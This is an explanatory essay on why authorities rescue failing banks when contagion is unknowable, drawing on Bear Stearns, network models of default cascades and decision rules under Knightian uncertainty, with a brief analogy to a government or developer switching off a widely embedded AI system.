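# Unknown Contagion and the Case for Rescue, from Failing Banks to Embedded AI Systems

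## Why would anyone rescue a failing firm without knowing what its failure would do?

When a large bank is about to run out of cash, its regulator may have one weekend to decide whether to let it fail. Once markets reopen, lenders and depositors will act on whatever they have heard, and it will be too late to choose. The regulator knows roughly what a rescue would cost, but it is largely guessing what the failure would do to other banks, the bank's customers and the wider economy. Governments in this position often pay, and Nosal and Ordoñez (2013), in *Uncertainty as Commitment*, note that most countries have done so in banking crises as far back as the 1800s.

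In *Actions by the New York Fed in Response to Liquidity Pressures*, Geithner (2008) described one such weekend in detail to a US Senate committee. He was then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the part of the US central bank that deals with Wall Street. On the evening of Thursday 13 March 2008, the securities regulator told him that the investment bank Bear Stearns would file for bankruptcy the next morning. The New York Fed sent examiners to read the firm's books overnight. At five on Friday morning, officials agreed to make a short loan through the bank JPMorgan Chase to keep Bear Stearns going until the weekend. Customers kept leaving all Friday. Several firms considered buying Bear Stearns, but only JPMorgan would make a binding offer, and on Sunday morning it too grew nervous about how much risk it would take on. The New York Fed then agreed to lend $30 billion against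 Bear Stearns' assets, and the parties announced the deal just before Asian markets opened on Sunday night.

This was a rescue, meaning an action that authorities take or arrange to keep a failing firm's obligations or services going. The owners may still lose money. Bear Stearns' shareholders lost heavily and the firm became part of JPMorgan, but JPMorgan guaranteed its short-term debts.

### The argument in four premises

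The case for rescue under this kind of ignorance rests on four claims:

1. The damage from failure has no known upper limit.
2. The cost of rescue does have one.
3. There is no time to learn more before deciding.
4. Whoever allowed the failure will take the blame for what follows.

Officials in 2008 admitted that they could say little about how much damage a failure would do. Geithner told the senators that a sudden failure would have brought "unpredictable but severe consequences". In *Developments in the financial markets*, the Fed's chairman, Bernanke (2008), called the potential damage "severe and extremely difficult to contain". That October the German government defended its rescue of Hypo Real Estate, a commercial property lender, by saying that the damage would have been "incalculably large", a phrase that Morrison and White (2011), in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory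 Forbearance*, take from press reports. None of these statements contains a figure. The case for rescue requires only that nobody can show the damage would stay below the price of the rescue, not that the damage would be infinite.

The potential cost of the Bear Stearns rescue did have a limit. Under the final terms, the New York Fed would lend $29 billion against assets then valued at $30 billion, and JPMorgan would bear the first $1 billion of any loss, so the Fed could lose its $29 billion only if the assets became worthless. Officials had to work for that limit. Geithner explained that buying more time would have required open-ended lending to a firm whose customers were fleeing, and the New York Fed was not prepared to guarantee the firm's debts itself. The cost was less clearly limited in Germany. A €35 billion plan for Hypo Real Estate collapsed when a group of banks pulled out, and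 DW's *Germany Saves Ailing Bank* (2008) put the replacement, agreed late on a Sunday, at €50 billion. The same day, The Local's *Merkel pushes bank rescue to avert wider financial crisis* (2008) cited a newspaper report that the bank might need €100 billion by the end of 2009.

Rescue also creates moral hazard. As Bernanke (2010) told the commission that investigated the crisis, creditors who expect a rescue charge less for risk and watch the firm less closely, so the firm takes more risk than it should. Authorities arranging a rescue over a weekend cannot limit this harm either. The claim that rescue has a bounded cost is safest when it refers only to the money lent, and then only if the authorities have managed to cap the loan.

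The claim about time looks strong in the Bear Stearns case, where the examiners had one night to go through the books. But a government can also learn by waiting. In Nosal and Ordoñez's model, the government cannot tell at first whether a shock has hit one bank or all of them. If only one bank is in trouble, a healthy rival can take it over and no public money is needed. So a reasonably optimistic government doesn't rescue the first bank and waits to see whether others get into trouble. Nosal and Ordoñez think a motive of this kind partly explains why US officials let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt in September 2008. Waiting is sensible if the trouble comes from outside the banks, but a regulator who fears that one failure will cause the next has to worry that waiting will itself lead to more failures.

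Critics accused those same officials of bringing the financial system to the brink of collapse, and within days the government had rescued the insurer AIG. Officials have to defend rescues too. PBS NewsHour's *Bernanke Defends Fed's Role in Bear Stearns Deal* (2008) covers a Senate hearing on whether the Fed was justified in helping to finance the sale of Bear Stearns. The premise therefore has to be that officials are blamed more for a failure that spreads than for a rescue that may have been unnecessary.

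An official who cares nothing for her reputation could choose rescue for the public's sake if she accepts the claims about damage, cost and time. Fear of blame could also be enough on its own, so an official who doubts all three claims might still choose rescue to protect herself. The two decisions look the same from outside. The public-interest argument is also incomplete without a rule for weighing an unknown loss against a known cost.

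### Four ways for a failure to spread

Contagion is the spread of failure or loss from one firm to others, and a cascade is contagion in which each failure causes further failures. Both can happen through several channels, and predicting the spread requires different knowledge for each channel.

One bank's failure can spread to others through unpaid debts. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B $60 million, and B's equity, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts, is $50 million. If A fails and repays nothing, B loses more than its equity and becomes insolvent too. B's own lenders then also become insolvent if their losses exceed their equity. Many of the models that *Understanding Financial Contagion* (Caccioli, 2025) reviews use this mechanism. This channel is the easiest to study before a failure, because someone has a record of each loan.

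A large firm's failure can hurt firms that never dealt with it by forcing them to sell assets. Suppose a fund holds $100 million of bonds, $90 million of it bought with borrowed money. Its lender requires a 10 percent safety margin, called a haircut, so it lends 90 cents against each dollar of bonds. When a large firm fails, the lender becomes worried and raises the haircut to 20 percent. The fund's own $10 million now supports only $50 million of bonds, so it must sell half its holdings even before prices move. Other funds sell the same bonds for the same reason, the price falls, everyone who holds those bonds loses money, and lenders raise haircuts again. *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response* (Bernanke, 2012) describes this loop as running at full force around the time Bear Stearns nearly failed.

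Panic can spread to firms that merely resemble a troubled one. In the summer of 2007, investors worried about losses on subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. They stopped lending to investment vehicles that held such loans and, according to Bernanke's 2010 testimony, to vehicles that probably held none. Withdrawing was easier and safer than finding out what each vehicle held. Geithner expected a Bear Stearns bankruptcy to cast similar doubt on firms that resembled it only superficially. Morrison and White argue that panic can also spread through a shared regulator. If depositors rely on the regulator to keep bad banks out, one bank's failure is evidence that it does this poorly. Depositors may then leave other banks it supervises, even if the banks have made no loans to each other and hold no assets in common.

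**A firm's failure can harm others by cutting off a service they need.** When the only bank in a small town closes, shops have nowhere to deposit their takings, even if deposit insurance returns every dollar of savings. *Origins of Too-Big-to-Fail Policy* (Nurisso and Prescott, 2017) recounts that from 1951 American law allowed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, to prop up a failing bank whose operation was "essential to provide adequate banking service in the community". The understanding passed down within the agency was that Congress had lone rural banks in mind. The harm from losing a service depends on how quickly customers can find a substitute, and a balance sheet contains almost no information about that.

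A single failure can involve all of these at once. Bear Stearns had sold its trading partners contracts that protected them against losses elsewhere. If the firm had defaulted, they would have lost that protection and rushed to sell the collateral they held and buy new protection, in markets that were already fragile.

### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

An insurer that covers ten thousand houses cannot predict which ones will burn, but it can estimate roughly how many will. Economists call this risk when the outcome is unknown but its probabilities are reliable. When there are no reliable probabilities, they call it ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

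The difference matters because a regulator facing risk can do arithmetic. Nosal and Ordoñez begin with an economy of two banks and give probabilities that both, exactly one, or neither is in distress. If those probabilities were, to invent some numbers, 5, 20 and 75 percent, a government that saw a bank in distress and knew nothing else could work out that the chance of both being in distress was 5 in 25, or 20 percent. It could multiply that by the damage, compare the result with the cost of intervening, and update the estimate when more news arrived. The paper's title includes the word "uncertainty", but in Knight's terms this is risk, because the probabilities are known.

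A regulator facing a real failure does not have numbers like the 5 and the 20. Failures of very large firms are rare, each firm is tied to others by different contracts, and the strength of a panic depends on what thousands of lenders believe about one another. Regulators can still have some idea of the odds. Bernanke and Geithner both said that severe damage was likely, though neither gave a number or a limit. Most real decisions seem to fall between having such numbers and knowing nothing. The term "contagion uncertainty" covers this whole range, and means not knowing at the moment of decision how far a failure would spread.

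When nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster, people may ask for proof that it will not happen, and they can ask this about a failing firm of any size. The FDIC first used its power to save "essential" banks in 1971, when it rescued Unity Bank in Boston, which had about $11 million in assets and served a Black neighbourhood. Irvine Sprague, one of the agency's directors, later wrote that "no one could be sure" the bank's failure would not set off riots like those of the 1960s. The FDIC lent the bank $1.5 million, but the state closed it in 1982, and the FDIC recovered $200,000. In 1972 the agency rescued the Bank of the Commonwealth in Detroit, which had about $1.2 billion in assets, after the Federal Reserve had raised what Nurisso and Prescott call the "domino theory", that one large bank failure would cause many more.

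### Caution, error or self-protection

The tendency to rescue can be read in three ways. One is that it is sound caution. In his 2010 testimony, Bernanke defined a too-big-to-fail firm as one whose size, complexity, connections and critical functions mean that its sudden liquidation would severely harm the economy, and he called supporting such a firm in a crisis usually "the best of bad alternatives". He had made several of these decisions himself, so his verdict should carry somewhat less weight. Morrison and White reach a related conclusion from theory. They study forbearance, an authority's choice not to close or penalise a firm even though the rules would allow it to. In their model, a regulator with a middling reputation serves the public by quietly sparing a weak bank, because closing it would frighten depositors away from other banks that are still worth keeping. A regulator with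 a very strong reputation doesn't need to do this, and one with a very weak reputation oversees a banking system that is not worth saving.

A less flattering explanation is that officials overestimate the danger of a failure. Helwege (2009), in *Financial Firm Bankruptcy and Systemic Risk*, argues that conventional wisdom overstates both the risk of contagion and the chaos of bankruptcy. Some modelling supports this view. Caccioli reports that when researchers fit models of unpaid interbank loans to real banking systems, they typically find little contagion. But these models cover only one channel, and Morrison and White object that they leave out the loss of confidence in regulators. Officials may also give too little weight to the risk-taking that rescues encourage. Nurisso and Prescott conclude from Sprague's account that the FDIC's directors knew about this effect but put short-term worries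 first.

Officials may rescue a firm to protect themselves. *Too Big to Fail in Financial Crisis*, a review of forty years of American experience, reports the accusation that regulators exaggerated the threat and rescued firms to serve their own "career interests". The Minneapolis Fed's *Too Big to Fail* accepts that personal advantage may play a part, but says officials protect the creditors of large banks primarily because they fear that failures will spread.

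These explanations can all be partly true, even of a single decision by one official, but they predict different things. If rescue is sound caution, it should become rarer when officials have better information or customers have good substitutes. If it is error, the feared cascades should mostly not happen when governments let firms fail, and officials should be slow to notice this. If it is self-protection, decisions should change with who would be blamed, even when the danger to the public stays the same.

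### When the failure is a switch-off

The same reasoning can apply to an embedded AI system, a model that many organisations have built into their work, so that removing it interrupts their operations. Here "failure" means a switch-off, the withdrawal of the system from its users by its developer or on a government's order. A bank fails if its regulator does nothing, whereas an AI system keeps running unless the authority itself orders the interruption, so leaving the system on is the counterpart of rescue. Debts and forced sales matter much less than they do for a bank. The harm comes mainly from the loss of a service, as when a town loses its only bank, and how far it spreads depends heavily on whether each user has a fallback, such as an older model, a rival model or a manual process. The bank argument also assumes that only one side of the choice carries a harm with no known limit. That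 may not hold for AI, because the danger that made someone consider a switch-off may have no known limit either.

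## Why can nobody say in advance how far a failure will spread?

Since about 2000, economists have closely modelled contagion through unpaid debts, which is the easiest channel to study. Their models suggest that even in this channel, a regulator with nearly perfect records could badly misjudge how far a failure would spread.

### Who can pay whom

When banks owe each other money, what one bank can pay depends on what the others pay it. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, worked out all the payments at once. In their model, each bank adds its outside assets to whatever other banks pay it. If the total covers its debts, it pays in full. Otherwise it hands over everything it has, and creditors of equal rank share the money in proportion to their claims. As a formula, bank *i* pays

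*p_i* = min( *L_i* , *e_i* + Σ_j *π_ji* *p_j* )

where *L_i* is its total debt, *e_i* is its outside assets, and *π_ji* is the fraction of bank *j*'s payments that goes to bank *i*. Eisenberg and Noe proved that some set of payments always satisfies this rule for every bank, and that under mild conditions only one does.

Suppose Bank A owes Bank B 100. B has 10 of other assets and owes Bank C 90. C has no other assets and owes households 80. If everyone pays, B has equity of 20 and C has equity of 10. If A fails, how far the losses spread depends on how much of its debt A can repay.

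| A repays | B has | B pays C | C pays households | Further failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 95 | 90 | 80 | None |
| 75% | 85 | 85 | 80 | B |
| 65% | 75 | 75 | 75 | B and C |

B fails if A repays less than 80 percent, and C fails too if A repays less than 70 percent. An official who knows every debt exactly, but can only estimate that A's creditors will get back between 65 and 85 percent, cannot tell whether the failure will stop at A or take down both other banks. She cannot wait for the true figure either, because liquidating a failed bank may take months or years, as it did with Lehman Brothers (Battiston, 2016, lecture slides, *The Price of Complexity in Financial Networks*).

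In this version of the model, the network only moves losses around. When A repays 65 percent, the 35 it fails to pay is split among B's owners, who lose 20, C's owners, who lose 10, and households, who lose 5. Real bankruptcies also destroy value, through legal fees and hurried sales. Suppose B's failure destroys 10 of its assets. If A repays 75 percent, B can pay C only 75 instead of 85, so C fails as well and the total loss rises from 25 to 35. According to FINEXUS's *PNAS Publication* (2016), a summary of research by Battiston's centre in Zurich, the complexity of the network would not matter if bankruptcy caused no such losses or if everyone could anticipate them exactly.

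### Why a good record proves little

How far a failure spreads also depends on how many banks lent to the failing one. Suppose there are ten other banks with equity of 10 each, and the failure causes a total loss of 30 to its lenders. If the failing bank borrowed from only one of the ten, that lender fails and its depositors bear the remaining 20, but the other nine banks lose nothing. If it borrowed equally from all ten, each loses 3 and none fails. If the total loss is 120 instead, the single lender still fails alone, but ten equal lenders lose 12 each and all fail.

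So spreading the loans protects the banks completely against a loss of 99 but not at all against a loss of 101. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi showed that dense networks generally absorb small shocks and amplify large ones. Gai and Kapadia found that contagion is unlikely but severe when it happens. *Information Loss in Scalar Monetary Aggregation*, a 2026 paper that summarises both results, adds that the likelihood of contagion does not consistently rise or fall as banks form more links. In *Mapping Systemic Risk* (2015), Smerlak, Stoll and colleagues calculated how many creditors each bank needs to prevent a single shock from spreading through the whole network. That number depends on interest rates and on how much banks have borrowed, so a network could become dangerous even if its links stay the same.

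Surviving ten small failures is therefore little evidence that a banking system would survive a large one. The same pattern affects whether a regulator can refuse to help. *Bail-Ins and Bailouts* (Bernard, Capponi and Stiglitz, 2022) studies a regulator who wants other banks to pay for a rescue and threatens to do nothing if they won't. The banks believe the threat only if doing nothing would cost the regulator less than stepping in. In a dense network, they believe it when the shock is small but stop believing it as the shock grows.

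### Small errors in the data

*The price of complexity in financial networks* (Battiston, Caldarelli and colleagues, 2016), the article behind Battiston's slides, examines how well a regulator could estimate the chance of a systemic default, in which every bank in the network defaults. Even if the regulator knew the whole set of contracts with only small errors, those errors could produce large errors in the estimate, because they multiply along chains of lending.

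Putting invented numbers into Battiston's formulas for three banks shows this. Each bank has outside assets worth ten times its equity, and their value may rise or fall by up to 20 percent, with every change in that range equally likely. A bank that lends to other banks has lent them twice its equity. The regulator believes that a lender recovers 50 percent from a borrower that defaults, but the true figure is 40 percent.

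| Who lends to whom | Estimated chance that all default | True chance | True chance is higher by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star: one bank lends to the other two | 3.1% | 3.4% | 10% |
| Chain: the first lends to the second, the second to the third | 6.3% | 7.6% | 21% |
| Ring: as the chain, and the third lends to the first | 12.5% | 16.6% | 33% |

The regulator thinks a lender has a 50 percent chance of defaulting if its borrowers have defaulted, but the true chance is 55 percent, or 1.1 times her estimate. The star has one lender, so she makes this mistake once. In the ring she makes it three times, so the true figure is about 1.33 times her estimate (1.1 cubed). The error would be larger in longer chains. Mistaking the shape of the network causes an even larger error here, since a regulator who took the ring for a star would estimate 3.1 percent when the true figure was 16.6 percent.

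Mistakes of that kind are easy to make because outsiders rarely see the whole network. In *Systemic Risk Analysis on Reconstructed Economic and Financial Networks*, Cimini, Squartini and colleagues (2015) note that privacy severely limits access to financial data, and offer a way to reconstruct a plausible network from a sample of its links. Such estimates may not always be misleading. In *The Role of Entropy in Estimating Financial Network Default Impact*, Stutzer (2018) argues that one method of filling in unknown debts does not systematically bias his measure of how a default redistributes losses, though this doesn't mean the method gets the number of failures right.

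Where researchers have good data, the results have been hard to predict from the size of firms and banks alone. *Identifying Systemically Important Companies by Using the Credit Network of an Entire Nation* maps 50,159 Austrian firms and banks and includes every debt between banks and about 80 percent of what firms owed to banks. Several mid-sized banks and firms, with assets below €1 billion, turned out to matter to the whole system because of their position in the network.

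### Two outcomes from the same balance sheets

Even perfect data would not always show how far a failure will spread. Suppose Bank X and Bank Y have each lent the other 50. Each also has 90 of outside assets and owes its depositors 80. As long as both pay, each has assets of 140 against debts of 130. But if Y defaults and X recovers nothing in the short run, X has only 90 against the same 130, so it defaults too. X's default is in turn enough to make Y default. The same balance sheets are therefore consistent with both banks surviving and with both failing.

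*Interconnectedness as a source of uncertainty in systemic risk* (Roukny, Battiston and Stiglitz, 2018) shows when this can happen. The lending must include a closed loop in which each borrower's default could cause its lender to default. The chain from A to B to C has no loop, so anyone can start with A, which has lent to no other bank, work out what it pays, and then do the same for B and C.

This is consistent with Eisenberg and Noe, who assume that a defaulting bank still pays out everything it has. Under that assumption, X and Y would both survive. The second outcome appears when default itself suddenly makes a debt worth much less. Good collateral can prevent that outcome, and in this example 40 of collateral behind each loan would be enough.

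Roukny and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty as the gap between an optimistic estimate, which assumes the fewest possible defaults, and a pessimistic one, which assumes the most. For two identical banks that lend to each other, and shocks like those in the last table, the gap is

( *β*(1 − *R*) / 2*εσ* )²

where *β* is the bank's lending to the other bank and *ε* its outside assets, both as multiples of its equity, *R* is the share a lender recovers after a default, and *σ* is the size of the largest shock. With the figures used above (*β* = 2, *ε* = 10, *σ* = 0.2) and a recovery of 50 percent, the chance that both banks default is about 19 percent on the optimistic estimate and 25 percent on the pessimistic one. If lenders recover nothing, the estimates are 31 and 56 percent. Better balance-sheet data cannot close that gap, because both estimates already assume complete data.

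The outcome depends on what each bank expects the others to do. Roukny and colleagues point out that a regulator can push the banks towards one outcome or the other, even by accident. A rescue might therefore work mainly by convincing X that Y will pay. It also means that when no cascade follows a rescue, the rescue may have prevented one, or there may have been no danger to begin with.

### Lenders who cannot see the network

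Banks know even less than regulators do. In the three-bank example, C knows that it has lent to B, but it may not know that B has lent to A. When A fails, C has to consider that B might be in trouble. If twenty banks were in C's position, each with a different borrower, and only one of those borrowers had lent to A, all twenty banks would have the same reason to worry. Even if no lender acted foolishly, all twenty might call in their loans to be safe, and nineteen healthy borrowers would lose their funding. Roukny and colleagues credit Caballero and Simsek with the general argument that uncertainty about who is exposed to whom can cause panic and forced sales, even by healthy banks.

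In that story, investors at least suspect a link between the banks. Dicks and Fulghieri (2018), in *Uncertainty Aversion and Systemic Risk*, show how panic could spread between banks with no link. They wanted to explain how trouble in the fairly small subprime mortgage market, with estimated losses of $100 billion to $300 billion, could lead to losses of more than $10 trillion on world stock markets. In their model, investors do not know the true odds, and they judge any set of investments by the worst odds they find plausible.

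In a simplified version, an investor has $1 in a bank that lends to farms and $1 in a bank that lends to shipping firms. Each dollar pays $2 if the bank's loans succeed and nothing if they fail, and she can take either dollar back now. She thinks the chance of success may be 60 percent at both banks, or 90 percent at one and 40 percent at the other. She doesn't find it plausible that both are terrible.

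While she holds both deposits, the worst case is 60 percent odds at each bank, which gives an expected $2.40, more than the $2 she could withdraw. But if she leaves the farm bank, only the shipping bank's odds matter to her, and the worst case there is 40 percent. Her remaining dollar then looks worth 80 cents, so she withdraws it too, even though she has heard nothing new about shipping.

The same caution makes her slower to run. An investor who trusted the 60 percent figure would withdraw from the farm bank once bad news cut its $2 payoff by more than a sixth, and would keep her money in the shipping bank. The cautious investor keeps both deposits until the cut exceeds a third, because each deposit makes the other look safer, and then she withdraws both. Dicks and Fulghieri prove more generally that when investors dislike ambiguity, it takes worse news to start a run, but the run hits every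 bank.

In this theory, when uncertainty is low, a central bank can stop a run by helping only the bank in trouble. When uncertainty is high, the rescue must also cover banks that have had no bad news. At very high levels, banks may stop lending altogether, and extra cash from the central bank won't get them to start again. If this is right, uncertainty about contagion helps cause contagion and makes rescues more expensive. That weakens the claim that rescue has a bounded cost, because the official may not know at the start how many banks she will have to cover. But the theory depends heavily on its assumptions about investors. An investor who believed that both banks could be terrible at once would be much less reassured by holding deposits in both.

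### The evidence that networks matter less

Other researchers find that unpaid debts pose much less danger. Glasserman and Young (2015) used the clearing model to put upper limits on contagion without knowing who owes what to whom. They mainly needed each bank's size, its leverage and the share of its debts owed to other financial firms.

Suppose a failing bank owes 1,000, a quarter of it to other banks, and will repay 90 percent. Those banks lose a total of 25. If each has equity of 10 and fails only after losing all of it, the original loss can bring down at most two of them, however the loans are arranged.

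In 2011, Upper reviewed simulations that applied such models to actual lending between banks, and similarly concluded that contagion through these loans looked unlikely but could be very costly if it occurred. Caccioli reached the same conclusion in a more recent review.

Battiston objects that the method makes this result almost inevitable. In stress tests based on Eisenberg and Noe's model, total losses always equal the initial loss, however large or complex the network, so he thinks the tests overstate how sound the system is. The limit of two failures in the example above no longer holds if each bankruptcy destroys value. Glasserman and Young themselves stressed that bankruptcy costs and lost confidence could magnify a shock.

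Battiston and his co-workers developed an alternative called DebtRank, in which losses spread before anyone defaults. If a borrower loses half its equity, its lenders immediately mark down the value of its debt, and then their own lenders do the same. In a rough version of this calculation, a bank whose loans to other banks equal its equity loses as much through the network as it lost directly. That may overstate the losses when a weakened borrower goes on to repay in full, as many do. The true losses through this channel probably lie between the two methods' estimates, and the choice of method affects the estimate more than most details of the data.

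Neither side of this argument covers forced sales, panic, lost services or damage to a regulator's reputation, which are other channels of contagion. The simulations of unpaid loans also leave out lenders who hoard cash. Bernard and colleagues add forced sales to a clearing model. In their model, each extra sale goes to a buyer who is slightly worse at managing the asset, so one bank's sales reduce what every other bank can raise by selling.

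Most of these models also hold the banks' behaviour fixed. De Caux, McGroarty and Brede (2016), in *The evolution of risk and bailout strategy in banking systems*, cite Upper on this omission and simulate banks that copy their more profitable rivals. In the simulations, risk builds up in quiet periods, most cascades stay small, and a few run through the whole system. In the short run, more frequent rescues make the cascades smaller. Once banks have adapted, occasional rescues make cascades larger than they would be with no rescues, and this effect reverses only when rescues become frequent enough to block system-wide cascades. The model is deliberately abstract, so no one should rely on its exact thresholds, but it suggests that a network map drawn before a change in rescue policy could mislead officials afterwards.

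### What an official can learn in a weekend

Officials can learn something about the direct losses in two days. Examiners can list the failing firm's main creditors, what it owes them and what collateral they hold. The New York Fed had people reading Bear Stearns' books within hours. If the largest creditors are banks that the same authority supervises, it should already have a fair idea of their equity. With those figures, officials can try several recovery rates, as in the three-bank table, to see which creditors would fail at each, and can work out a limit like Glasserman and Young's. If no other bank would fail at any plausible recovery rate, they have good reason to doubt that the failure will spread, at least through unpaid debts.

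She can't learn the recovery rate, because it depends on sales that have not happened yet. She may also know little about creditors abroad or outside her authority, what they have lent to each other, or which funds would have to sell the same bonds on Monday. More time would help with some of this, but perhaps not enough. Officials at the New York Fed had been watching the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management for some time before 14 banks agreed to put $3.6 billion into it in September 1998. Even so, the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, defended the plan as a matter of judgement. Bernard and colleagues quote him as saying that a forced liquidation could bring "large losses, or worse" to creditors, and to firms that had never dealt with the fund.

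She also cannot find out what thousands of lenders will believe on Monday morning, partly because they will be reacting to her. If she lets the firm fail, they learn something about how she would treat the next one. FINEXUS argues that when the chance and cost of a systemic default are this uncertain, risk-averse regulators become more likely to grant banks' requests for a rescue, which adds to moral hazard. On that argument, banks have something to gain from a network whose risks nobody can assess.

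## When does unknown contagion make rescue the right choice?

Not knowing how far a failure will spread can justify a rescue, but only when the rescue would cost much less than the damage officials fear and has a good chance of preventing it. To see why both conditions matter, suppose that letting a firm fail costs the public 10 if the damage stays contained and 1,000 if it spreads, and that a rescue costs 50 either way.

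| | Damage stays contained | Damage cascades |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Let the firm fail | 10 | 1,000 |
| Rescue it | 50 | 50 |

### Choosing with and without probabilities

If the probability of a cascade is *p*, the expected cost of letting the firm fail is

10(1 − *p*) + 1,000*p* = 10 + 990*p*

Rescue is the better choice when letting the firm fail has an expected cost above 50. This happens when *p* is above the break-even probability of 40/990, or about 4 percent. The break-even probability is low because an unnecessary rescue wastes only 40, while failing to prevent a cascade costs an extra 950. An official could carry out 23 unnecessary rescues for every cascade she prevented, and the total cost would still be lower than if she had let all the firms fail.

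She only needs to know whether *p* is above or below 4 percent. She should rescue the firm if her advisers put it somewhere between 5 and 30 percent, and let it fail if they put it between 1 and 3 percent. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) calls this bounded uncertainty and suggests break-even analysis for it. In his example, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, so a regulator should adopt it even if nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall. The method doesn't help when the range includes the break-even point, as a range of 1 to 20 percent would here.

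An official with no usable range could treat the two outcomes as equally likely, though Sunstein considers this assumption arbitrary. Letting the firm fail would then have an expected cost of 505, far more than the cost of rescue. But the result depends on how the outcomes are divided. Suppose her advisers split the contained outcome into 29 versions, such as "no other bank fails" and "one small bank fails", each costing 10. The cascade would then be one of 30 equally likely outcomes, and the expected cost of letting the firm fail would drop to 43, less than the cost of rescue.

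Other rules need no probabilities. Under the worst-case rule, also called maximin, she picks the option whose worst outcome is less bad. Letting the firm fail could cost at most 1,000 and rescuing it at most 50, so she rescues it. Under minimax regret, she compares how much more each option could cost than the best choice in hindsight, and picks the option with the smaller figure. Rescue could cost 40 more and letting the firm fail could cost 950 more, so she again rescues it.

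The worst-case rule ignores a lot of information. If a cascade cost only 51 instead of 1,000, an official following the rule would still pay for the rescue and risk wasting 40 to save 1. Under minimax regret, she would let the firm fail. Sunstein therefore recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much the official gives up by avoiding it. Officials can often estimate both without knowing any probabilities. In the original table, the official gives up at most 40 to avoid losing 950, so the worst-case rule looks sensible.

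Economists have long objected that only someone infinitely risk-averse would follow the worst-case rule. Anyone else would accept a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000 to save 40. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes a known probability, while the rule is meant for cases without one. He also concedes that such cases are rare in regulation. If an official can say that a cascade is less than 3 percent likely, the worst-case rule leads her to pay for a rescue that isn't worth its expected cost.

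She might still have a reason to rescue the firm. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two grounds for focusing on bad outcomes. One is pessimism about unknown probabilities, which no longer applies once an official learns that *p* is 3 percent. The other is a stronger concern for avoiding bad outcomes, which can remain when the odds are known. If the official counts a 3 percent chance of a cascade as though it were 6 percent, letting the firm fail has a weighted cost of about 69, and she prefers rescue. Buchak thinks the second ground is the better one. On that view, an official who wants to rescue a firm has to defend how much extra weight she gives to disaster, rather than just cite her ignorance of the odds.

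### When the rescue is uncertain too

The table assumes that a rescue costs exactly 50 and always works, but either assumption could be wrong. Hypo Real Estate, for example, needed a larger rescue than officials first planned. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| What happens if officials rescue the firm | Break-even probability | Worst-case rule | Minimax regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
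| It costs 50 and works | 4% | Rescue | Rescue |
| It costs 50 or 400, with equal chances | 22% | Rescue | Rescue |
| It costs 50 if the damage would have stayed contained, 400 if not | 6% | Rescue | Rescue |
| It costs 50, but half the time it doesn't stop a cascade | 8% | Let fail | Rescue |
| It costs 50 or 1,200, with equal chances | 62% | Let fail | Let fail |

The expected-cost calculation is the most sensitive to the price of the rescue. If the rescue might cost 400 whether or not it was needed, a cascade has to be more than five times as likely as before to justify it. The higher price matters much less if it arises only when a cascade was coming, because the rescue then prevents a loss of 1,000. The answers from the other two rules don't change until the possible cost of rescue approaches the cost of a cascade.

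In the fourth row, a rescue might not work, so its worst outcome is paying 50 and suffering the cascade anyway, for a total of 1,050. That is slightly worse than the 1,000 lost in a cascade without a rescue, so an official who follows the worst-case rule lets the firm fail. Under minimax regret she still rescues it, because the most she can regret about a rescue is wasting 50.

Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake, discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, has the same structure. Losing the lake is a harm of 12. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm land animals by 5. The worst outcome is to add the chemical and lose the lake anyway, a total harm of 17, so the worst-case rule favours doing nothing. Minimax regret favours treatment, because the greatest possible regret is 5 from treating the lake and 7 from leaving it alone. Hansson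 accepts the worst-case answer as the properly cautious one. But few people would call it cautious to withhold a bank rescue that has an even chance of preventing a loss of 1,000, only because it might waste 50.

### The precautionary principle

Supporters of rescue often argue as though the burden of proof falls on anyone who would let the firm fail. In environmental policy, this kind of reasoning is called the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protection against grave harm before anyone has shown that the harm is likely.

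The best-known statements of the precautionary principle differ in strength. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". An official could accept this and still decide against a rescue that costs too much. The Wingspread statement, from a 1998 conference of about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists, goes further. It calls for precautionary measures even when cause and effect are not fully established, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. For a failing bank, it isn't obvious who that is. The bank's owners took the original risks, but an official who wants to let it fail is proposing to expose everyone else to the consequences.

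The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried in 2006 to say when a worst-case rule is reasonable. He built on conditions that John Rawls had set out in his theory of justice, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four:

1. The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities.
2. She cares little about what she could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that she could not accept.
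4. The outcomes she considers are realistic.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew nothing about the odds would be foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

A bank rescue can meet these conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. A possible collapse of the banking system meets the third. The second is more doubtful, because the government could spend the rescue money on something else that matters. The fourth is the most useful in practice. To satisfy it, officials would have to name a credible way for the damage to spread, such as a particular unpaid debt or a likely forced sale. They could not just argue, as the FDIC did with Unity Bank, that nobody could be sure a failure would be harmless.

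Sunstein objects that Gardiner's conditions risk making the rule trivial. People should of course take precautions that cost almost nothing, but disputes arise over expensive ones, and then the second condition fails. His own version, in Sunstein (2006), *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, is to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons: people can fail to appreciate the expected cost of catastrophic losses, politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and some dangers have no known probabilities. The second reason gives little support for bank rescues, where the feared damage would arrive within days. Sunstein also warns in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that eliminating the worst case sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves.

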